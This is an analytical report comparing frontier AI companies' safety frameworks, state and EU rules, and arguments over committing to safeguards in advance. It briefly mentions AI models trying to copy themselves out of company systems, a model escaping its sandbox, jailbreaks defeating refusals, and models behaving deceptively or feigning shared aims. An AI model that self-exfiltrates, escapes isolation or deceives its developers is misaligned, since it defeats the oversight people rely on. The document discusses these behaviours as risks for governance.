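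xAI's security promise became more specific in the same rewrite. It used to describe its security as sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor". It now bases its controls on NIST 800-171, an American government standard for protecting sensitive information, and has outside evaluations of them (grade 2). It will also keep a written list of the attackers it means to withstand, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. The standard was not written for model weights, though, and xAI applies the same security whatever a model can do, so crossing a threshold changes nothing.

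### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates each model low, medium, high or critical for several dangerous abilities. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring the rating down to low or medium, and Microsoft tests the model again to check. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment", with the pause lasting "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk".

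Microsoft's commitment to halt is one of the clearest in any current framework. It covers training as well as release, uses "will" rather than "may", and has no exception for what rivals do. Its weakness is that Microsoft itself decides whether a mitigation is sufficient, and therefore whether the halt applies.

The clause is grade 3, but its test is weak. The retest has the same flaw as the one OpenAI abandoned in 2025, because a model that refuses direct requests may still comply when jailbroken. Microsoft includes adversarial testing in its evaluations, which reduces the problem, but it doesn't say how much effort the testers must make or how many failures it will accept.

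For a high-risk model, Microsoft requires security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". That is close to RAND's SL3, but Microsoft uses RAND's scale only as a benchmark and does not commit to meeting any level. For a critical model, it promises "the highest level of security safeguards" and acknowledges that more work is needed before such safeguards are effective. The February 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities Microsoft tracks. It has not set a threshold for either yet, so no test result in those areas can trigger a response.

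The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive a written case that risk has been reduced to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Amazon promises less. It will not deploy a model that crosses a threshold "until we have identified and implemented appropriate additional safeguards". Its one hint about what would be appropriate is that the safeguards should prevent malicious users from reliably getting the dangerous help, which moves the clause slightly from grade 5 towards grade 4. It lists safeguards against misuse, such as filtering the training data and moderating what users type, only as "examples", and most of the security controls it describes already protect its ordinary business. Amazon calls these controls a baseline for stronger measures still under design, so the framework covers what Amazon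 does today but not what it would add after a model crosses a threshold.

Amazon has not committed to halting development, which matters most for its threshold on AI research. A model reaches that threshold when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. The danger would come from Amazon's own use of such a model, but the framework limits only deployment and public release. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and make the "go/no-go decision". When a model crosses a threshold, the report goes to the Chief Security Officer, a company lawyer and the senior vice-president whose team built the model.

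### Nvidia and four smaller developers

The chipmaker Nvidia scores its own models from MR1 to MR5 according to the risk they pose. A frontier model automatically gets the top score because its uses are open-ended and it might help attackers. Safeguards do not normally lower the score, which avoids the problem with Microsoft's retest. But a frontier model gets the same score whether or not it can help build a weapon, so the score cannot show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Nvidia's response is to limit access to the weights at first to "essential personnel", with "rigorous security protocols". It also mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without defining when that is. Apart from the limit on access, the response is grade 5.

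G42, in Abu Dhabi, has a firmer clause than most larger companies. It defines four levels of security and four levels of protection against misuse, and matches them to its thresholds. If G42 cannot reach the required protection against misuse, deployment "must be restricted". If it cannot reach the required security, further work on the model's capabilities "must be paused". G42 defines the levels as outcomes, without tests (grade 4), and the top two are hard to tell apart. As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, security levels 3 and 4 must both resist concerted attempts at theft with state support.

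Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, must build a full set of tests for dangerous abilities once its models exceed 50% on a public coding benchmark. If the tests are late, Magic says, "we will halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready". Missing tests are an unusual reason for a halt. Outsiders could run the benchmark on a released model, so the 50% threshold is easier to check than almost any other trigger. Magic is vaguer about its other responses. It lists refusals and monitoring as things it "might" use, and will delay or pause development "in the worst case".

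Naver, a South Korean internet company, writes that it should deploy a system only if safeguards "have proven effective", but specifies no test of effectiveness. Cohere, in Canada, names many filters and security controls, but its framework has no clause under which it would hold back a model or stop developing it. The framework also doesn't cover AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because Cohere considers the research too immature.

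### Developers without a framework

Chinese developers had published nothing comparable when Stelling and colleagues compiled their list. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published the frameworks they promised. The same was true of Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

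A developer's lack of a published policy also affects other companies' promises, because several developers allow themselves to consider what rivals do. Google DeepMind, for example, can choose to match the security that others apply to similar models, but a rival with no published policy sets no minimum for it to match.

### The frameworks side by side

The table puts these clauses next to those of the three largest developers. "Not in the clause" means that the clause limits release or development without identifying who applies the limit.

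| Developer | Named security standard | Deployment limit | Halt commitment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own ASL-3 measures; about SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry | Only the delay in the next column | Delay if it is clearly ahead, or if every close rival is careful and it lags on safety | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Its own list of controls | No release at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a designated person |
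| Google DeepMind | SL2+ to SL4, recommended | No external release until a review accepts the risk | None | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta | None | No release until the risk is moderate or lower | Develop a critical model only if the risk is "within acceptable levels" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | NIST 800-171 | No release unless the risk is acceptable | Same condition applies to development | Nobody named |
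| Microsoft | None fixed; RAND's scale as a benchmark | Rating must fall to low or medium | Pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Amazon | Its own controls, including named encryption standards | No deployment without "appropriate" safeguards | None | Senior leadership |
| NVIDIA | None | None | "Mechanisms to pause" when necessary | Not in the clause |
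| G42 | Its own four levels | Restricted if protection falls short | Pause if security falls short | Not in the clause |
| Magic | RAND's recommendations, no level | Safeguards required before wide release | Halt if tests are not ready | Not in the clause |
| Naver | None | Safeguards must "have proven effective" | None | Not in the clause |
| Cohere | Its own controls | None | None | No such clause |

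No developer in the table commits itself unconditionally to a numbered RAND level. Those that identify a decision-maker all choose someone inside the company.

### What the systematic comparisons measured

Three organisations have compared the frameworks, and their results differ partly because they ask different questions. For its December 2025 edition, METR checked twelve frameworks for the presence of nine elements and quoted the relevant passages. METR found that all twelve included deployment safeguards and all but Naver's included protection for model weights. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

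These counts are generous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Nvidia among the eight because of its "mechanisms to pause", and Google DeepMind because it lists conditions for accepting a risk, although its framework no longer mentions a hold. However, the paper leaves Magic out of the nine that would halt deployment, even though Magic requires safeguards before wide release.

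The edition also predates the 2026 rewrites by Anthropic, Meta and xAI. By METR's standard, xAI would probably now count among the companies that commit to halting development, since it says it will "only proceed" with development if the risk is acceptable. But xAI's rewrite also deleted its numerical targets, so a higher count would not necessarily mean firmer commitments.

SaferAI measures how fully each developer has described its commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on their 65 criteria. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

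One of the study's four parts covers mitigation. It includes whether a developer specifies its safeguards in advance and verifies that they work. The scores on this part were:

- Anthropic 41% and OpenAI 38%
- Microsoft 28%, Google DeepMind 27%, G42 24%, Amazon 23% and Meta 20%
- Nvidia 14%, Cohere 12%, Magic 8%, Naver 8% and xAI 5%

A company that copied the best existing answer to every question in this part would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement that Stelling and colleagues want by adopting wording a competitor already uses, without any new science. Stelling and colleagues check whether a process exists, not whether it is well designed, so they do not claim that such a score would make a company safe.

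SaferAI counts the pause commitment towards a different part, on analysing and evaluating risk, where no company scored above 28%. Microsoft got 13% there and Magic 14%, although both explicitly promise to stop and METR records a yes for each. The two results are compatible because the pause is only one of many criteria in that part, but METR's quotations show more clearly than SaferAI's totals which companies promise to halt.

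The same division explains why xAI scored lowest of all on mitigation even though it had numerical conditions for release at the time. Thresholds and measures of whether safeguards work count towards the risk analysis score, where xAI got 21%, above the median of 17%. The company had set a target for its safeguards but had described little of how it would meet it.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, which produced the scores, helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. Anthropic's lead is based on version 2.2 of its policy, and Anthropic has since replaced that version's required safeguards and halt. A high score also doesn't prove good conduct. xAI had promised to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety document.

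The Future of Life Institute grades what companies do as well as what they promise. Its July 2026 index is the only one of the three published since Anthropic and Meta rewrote their policies. The panel considers whether thresholds trigger specific responses, but it also judges matters that a framework may not mention, so a company can make up for a vague halt clause with good work in other areas.

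Meta and Google DeepMind rank differently depending on whether a scorecard covers only their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead, by 21% to 20%, because it described threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute's index and another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, both rated Google DeepMind higher, the latter by 20% to 5%. Both also give credit for things outside the framework, such as published safety research.

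The disagreement does not extend to safeguards, as SaferAI's mitigation scores also favour Google DeepMind over Meta, by 27% to 20%. Meta was ahead overall because it scored better on identifying, analysing and governing risk, and the version of its framework that SaferAI scored still contained the promise to stop.

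## Do laws require developers to name their safeguards in advance?

For the most part, they do not. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides what to promise in it. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to outline beforehand what they would do at each level of risk, and to adopt a list of security controls or equivalents. None of the three requires a specific safeguard against misuse.

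### California: how a developer "approaches" mitigation

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the security of its unreleased model weights, and "applying mitigations" based on the results of its assessments.

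The law therefore requires developers to describe their approach to mitigation, but not to name a safeguard or achieve a particular result. The hypothetical Company B's clause, which calls for committee review and "appropriate mitigations", would probably meet this requirement because it describes how B approaches mitigation.

By the day it releases a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details. Outsiders may learn about the safeguards at that point, but they could not have predicted them. The law does not require anyone independent to check the safeguards. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

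### New York: the same list, "in detail"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its item on mitigation is almost identical to California's, but the sentence introducing it is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a framework must describe "in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each subject.

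The state could argue that a clause as thin as Company B's does not meet the "in detail" requirement. However, B could answer with ten pages on who sits on its committee and how often it meets, and still not name a filter. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act and could use them to define "in detail." The act also invites the office to consider additional requirements, but these concern reporting and publication, not the strength of safeguards.

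An early draft in the New York State Senate required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was only a grade 4 standard, but it would have applied regardless of what a company had promised in its own framework. The final act has no such duty. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature met her objection by adopting California's disclosure rules, but it could instead have written more specific safeguards into the act.

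Andrew Gounardes, a state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, has since tried to add minimum standards for frameworks. His May 2026 bill would require the new office to set them by 1 July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026). Another of his bills concerns outside verification that developers comply with their own frameworks. Both bills went to committee.

### The EU code: risk tiers

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign get more legal certainty and less paperwork than those that prove compliance by other means. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and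 security chapter, and Meta is not a signatory.

That chapter, in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), singles out four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory must divide the risk into "measurable" tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The signatory's framework must include a "high-level description" of the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

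Together, these rules require a signatory to describe how it will respond to a threshold it has not yet reached. Anthropic made a similar promise about ASL-4 in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. The code's requirement is easier to meet because a "high-level" description could be a sentence or two, and the company may revise it if it records what it changed and why.

The code requires safeguards against misuse to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking. It lists eight kinds of safeguard, from filtering training data to releasing a model in stages, but only as examples. Amazon also promises "appropriate" safeguards, but the code defines the word, as suitable and necessary for reducing the risk, and signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. A company whose filters were far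 worse than its rivals' would struggle to defend them. Signatories must also test whether their safeguards work, normally with independent evaluators taking part. The code still requires an outcome without setting a figure that the safeguards must reach.

### The EU code: the security goal

The code is much more exact about security. Each signatory must set a Security Goal that identifies the attackers it means to keep out. The goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which the code defines as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers. Insiders include dishonest employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Anthropic's decision in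 May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard fits poorly with this requirement. The goal need not cover governments unless the company expects them to attack.

The code also names controls. A signatory must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, check at least every six months who and what is authorised to use them, and run background checks on people who could get access. A signatory may substitute another control if it achieves the same objective, and may introduce the controls in stages as its models become more capable. Some controls apply only "as appropriate". Even so, the code both defines an attacker and names controls, which few of the developers' own frameworks do.

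A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This works like a marginal-risk clause.

### The EU code: whether to proceed

Under the code, signatories will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, signatories must make them acceptable before proceeding. They must restrict or withdraw the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

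This commitment to halt covers training and internal use as well as release, and it applies even if rivals are careless. Anthropic's own policy is narrower because it lets the company proceed without delay if a close competitor is careless. By signing the code, Anthropic has accepted a broader rule for the models the code covers.

The weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" risk and decides whether it has met them. It must still justify the criteria, allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and explain in a report on each model why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's AI Office receives the framework without redactions and the report with almost none, while the public may get only summaries. So a regulator can challenge the reasoning, which no one outside the company could do under most of the voluntary frameworks.

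### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The document does not mention the RAISE Act. Its thresholds come almost word for word from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the responses attached to them do not.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
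|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Thresholds in biology and cybersecurity | High and Critical | Tier 2 and tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| Response at High or tier 2 | Safeguards that meet the High standard | No response specific to the tier |
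| Response at Critical or tier 3 | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No response specific to the tier |
| Rule on release | No release at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | No release if risk is above acceptable levels, until added measures "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| Manipulation | Not a tracked category | Covered, but without tiers |

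OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and applies the same release rule to every tier. A model may continue in development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI does not say what happens to a model in training whose risk is too high. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but the document doesn't include them.

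Two parts of the document do not fully match the laws. First, OpenAI adopted a much lower figure for severe harm but kept capability descriptions written for far larger catastrophes, so a model could fall short of tier 2 and still contribute to an attack that kills 60 people. Second, the EU code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain those tiers and the description of safeguards that the code requires for each one.

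The security section is more specific than the one on misuse. It commits OpenAI to encryption, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access and regular outside audits. It also describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with little access to the outside. The Hugging Face escape two months later doesn't prove that OpenAI breached the document, because OpenAI had promised isolation but did not guarantee that it would hold. The public document also doesn't identify the attackers that OpenAI's security should withstand.

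### What OpenAI places beyond the law

OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI doesn't list those practices and gives only two examples of how the framework differs from the law: it may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on the amounts of computing power that bring a model under the law.

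The High standard and the halt at Critical are the most important commitments that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. Their placement there may affect whether anyone can enforce them. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a clause in the Preparedness Framework. The new document has no such clause, so it could not support the same complaint.

OpenAI's choice of document may not settle the matter, however. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. California could argue that both count, while OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework, which it has identified. Either way, the law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading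 statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had earlier separated its legal compliance plan from its voluntary safety policy in the same way. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). That plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, also covers its duties under other regulations. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

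The compliance document covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, while the current Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, has no threshold for any of these. But the general halt commitment that Anthropic removed in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy.

Google has signed the EU code, but it is unclear whether it keeps a compliance document separate from its Frontier Safety Framework. If it does not, California could presumably hold Google to the framework, including its ban on external release before an internal review accepts the risk.

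### Does the law sharpen promises or protect vague ones?

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This improves on voluntary policies, but developers can still weaken their commitments openly, and the rule covers only the document that the law governs. Anthropic also wanted legislation that would not "lock in specific technical approaches", so it sees the lack of named safeguards as a merit.

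CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the EU code's safety and security chapter sets a minimum standard for risk management "that goes far beyond current industry practices". The experts who led the drafting called it the best framework of its kind in the world, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET's claim is strongest for security and for the duty to plan for a tier not yet reached. It is weaker for misuse, where the code lets each company decide which safeguards are robust enough.

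Other lawyers describe SB 53 more modestly. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it works through "policymaking and reporting" and does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. It bases that verdict on scoring the law against one list of principles, so the verdict carries less weight than the text of the statute.

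The statute gives developers a reason to be vague, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum for what those frameworks must promise. Suppose Company A promises filters that block 99% of harmful requests, then releases a model whose filters block 98%. It has broken its own framework, and the state can seek a fine. Company B could release the same model with filters that block 60%, call them appropriate, and be much harder to penalise. Every figure in a compliance document therefore adds legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise Company A to delete the number or move it to a voluntary policy.

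Developers' conduct since SB 53 took effect only partly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their more specific commitments in documents they treat as separate from the law. xAI replaced its numerical targets with the EU code's wording, but did not say the code was the reason. But Meta published illustrative figures for its safeguards in April 2026, and Microsoft still promises plainly to pause. The state laws do not stop a company from being specific, and its investors, customers or staff may want it to be.

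Signatories to the EU code gain less from being vague, because they must show the AI Office a description of their response at each tier and defend it. But that description can stay private. When Astra reached what the compliance document calls tier 3 in cybersecurity, the public had no such description to compare with OpenAI's actions.

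## Is it better to fix the response beforehand or to decide when the threshold is reached?

Developers do best to settle some parts of the response beforehand and leave others open. Years ahead, they can decide what they may not do with a dangerous model, who can allow them to proceed, and which proven protections they will keep as a minimum. They have good reason to wait before choosing specific defences against a danger nobody has yet seen. The two sides disagree most about the harder case where no adequate defence exists and competitors carry on regardless.

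### The case for deciding early

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is an early and thorough statement of this case. Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the first responsible scaling policies. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His main example is a model that can advise an attacker on chemical or biological weapons. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give that person a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy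 the model or even keep it.

Karnofsky, who advocates deciding early, fixed the result that safeguards must achieve and the penalty for falling short, but he did not specify measures such as filters or locks. He suggested that expert testers attack the safeguards and certify them only if the attacks fail.

One argument for fixing the response beforehand is commercial pressure. When a company makes its promise, the dangerous model doesn't exist yet, so the promise costs no sales. In the month of release, the company has a finished model, waiting customers and rivals with similar products. Early promises are also easier to agree on, as METR hoped in 2023, because people who doubt the danger give up little beyond the cost of testing.

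Another argument for fixing the response beforehand is that some safeguards take a long time to develop. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests, and good security takes years to build. A company that estimates when a dangerous ability will arrive can work backwards from that date and hire the people it needs. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as reporting that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

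He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that could not release a powerful model without strong safeguards would have to compete on safeguards too. Regulators could then turn the commitments that had proved practical into law, perhaps within about two years. California and New York did pass laws on roughly that schedule, but the laws require developers to have a framework and let them choose its safeguards.

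The argument about commercial pressure holds only if the commitment is still in force when the pressure arrives, and a company that writes its own policy can change it in the month it releases a model. Karnofsky warned in the same paper that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities".

A fixed response can also shift pressure onto the judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold. If crossing it means a costly pause, everyone in the company has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He has described feeling enormous pressure of this kind over the thresholds that would have required ASL-4, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published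 by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among the main justifications for the rewrite.

This problem is serious, but deciding later does not remove it. Under a promise of "appropriate mitigations", the same people feel the same pressure when they judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and outsiders have even less to check that judgement against. A developer can reduce the pressure on the threshold decision by letting an outsider decide whether the model has crossed it, or by treating the threshold as crossed when in doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

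### The case for waiting

Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that the science behind these commitments was immature. Tests and safeguards that looked sensible then might look ill-conceived a year or two later, and the worst risk might be one that nobody had thought of. He also thought if-then commitments suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. As a partial answer, he argued that different threats often call for the same protection. Strong security for model weights, for example, would probably help against dangers not yet on anyone's list. Uncertainty about future threats therefore justifies leaving some safeguards undecided, but not delaying those that would help against almost any threat.

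Three months later, Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should develop risk management much as they develop AI products, by releasing early versions and improving them. His later defence of Anthropic's rewrite follows from this view. He always regarded the 2023 policy as a first version, and he regrets that many readers took it as a permanent commitment.

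His experience at Anthropic led him to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed. A good commitment helps prevent bad decisions later, but a bad one can get in the way of doing the right thing. Safety staff spend time on compliance when something else would reduce more risk. Colleagues who think a requirement is unreasonable follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and some come to resent safety work in general.

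His example is the ASL-3 security standard. Some staff thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met that weaker requirement without its new limits on outgoing data. The company put much of its effort into those limits and a few other measures, and he worries that it neglected the many small, dull improvements that protect against all sorts of attack.

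This example is weaker evidence against fixed safeguards than it seems. By then Anthropic had replaced its 2023 list with an outcome standard, and staff disagreed because the standard did not make clear which attackers it covered. A promise to reach RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disgruntled insiders, would have answered much of that question, though it might have required more than Anthropic could do in time.

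Karnofsky is more positive about the filters against biological weapons. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. The filters needed help from people all over the company, who had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A publicly declared goal gave the officer in charge a reason to insist on that help. Karnofsky remains unsure whether the result justified the effort.

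Karnofsky concludes that goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. The ASL-4 goals failed that test. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to withstand state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

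He is probably right about what motivates staff. But a condition for proceeding, unlike a target, is meant to hold a company back when it can't meet the condition. If a model is dangerous enough to need protection from governments, a company that reaches a more modest goal on time still leaves the model unprotected from them.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite when it published version 3.0 in February 2026. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available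 before such trials finish.

The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected this because it would go against the spirit of the policy.

The ambiguity explains why a crossing failed to rally anyone else. It does not show that the prescribed safeguards were wrong, and Anthropic still applied them in 2025. It is a much better argument against an open-ended halt, because a company that must stop whenever it cannot prove safety might have to stop for years while nobody outside sees any danger. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that if a company stopped on such evidence, the public would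 think it was crying wolf.

Williams and Freund see more value in a pause, which they think would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they were less troubled than other critics when it dropped the commitment.

### Would one company's halt make anyone safer?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the rewrite by arguing that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors went ahead. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would welcome a rival's pause. He also thinks a company in the lead can propose a general slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out.

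How far this is true depends on the danger. It is often true for misuse, because a terrorist can switch to another company's equally helpful model. It is much less convincing for the first company to reach the capability, since no equivalent model exists until another company catches up.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary from April 2026, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first. The old marginal-risk clause applied only once a less careful developer had crossed a threshold or was about to. The new policy still requires a delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, but Anthropic may continue if it is only probably ahead.

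The argument is weaker still for accidents inside a company. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If one developer stops, the chance falls by about a fifth, to 3.9%, even if the other four change nothing. A developer's own models can therefore add danger whatever its rivals do.

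Protecting model weights is also useful whatever rivals do. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that if careful developers do it badly, the people most willing to steal a model and run it without precautions gain an advantage in the race. A company worried about reckless competitors therefore has an extra reason to protect its weights.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that a company that stops will lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but outsiders can't easily test it. The argument also coincides with the company's commercial interest, so it should carry less weight when the company alone decides whether it applies.

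### What a broken promise costs

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly instead of quietly breaking its policy later, but he still regards the change as breaking a promise that people had relied on. He cites a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic and insisted that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He nevertheless calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

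Mowshowitz thinks public anger enforced the commitment. He reads Karnofsky as treating that anger as another reason to stop making commitments, which would remove the only enforcement. He accepts that published goals make good conduct more likely, but calls them "weak precommitment devices" for a company that later changes its mind. He also thinks Karnofsky contradicts himself. Karnofsky argues that governments find it easier to require what companies already do, which Mowshowitz sees as a reason for companies to commit to more.

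Anthropic's defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that the policy always allowed revisions. Karnofsky says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy if he had known how people would treat revisions. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, concedes that staff, himself included, made the policy sound firmer in 2023 and 2024 than they should have. But he thinks nobody could sensibly specify precise thresholds years ahead, and that trying led to bad priorities.

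Both sides describe the same trade-off. A promise won't restrain a company under pressure if the company can drop it without consequence, but companies will promise very little if every revision brings disgrace. A developer can ease this trade-off by including terms for revision in the original promise, such as who must approve a change and how much notice the public gets. Anthropic's board approved the 2025 and 2026 changes, but critics learned of them only when they took effect.

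Williams and Freund judge the rewrite against the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have made it fall behind. It could have kept the commitment and then invoked its marginal-risk clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, in which Anthropic drops the commitment, explains why, and publishes more about its risks.

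They also think Anthropic could have kept more firm promises that it could meet alone, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. Their preference therefore supports dropping an unconditional halt, but not leaving everything else flexible.

Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine he worries that, without a threshold that can halt development, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what a commitment written in 2020 would have contained, such as a pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It concludes that companies should pause now, because models have since done or nearly done such things and nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate.

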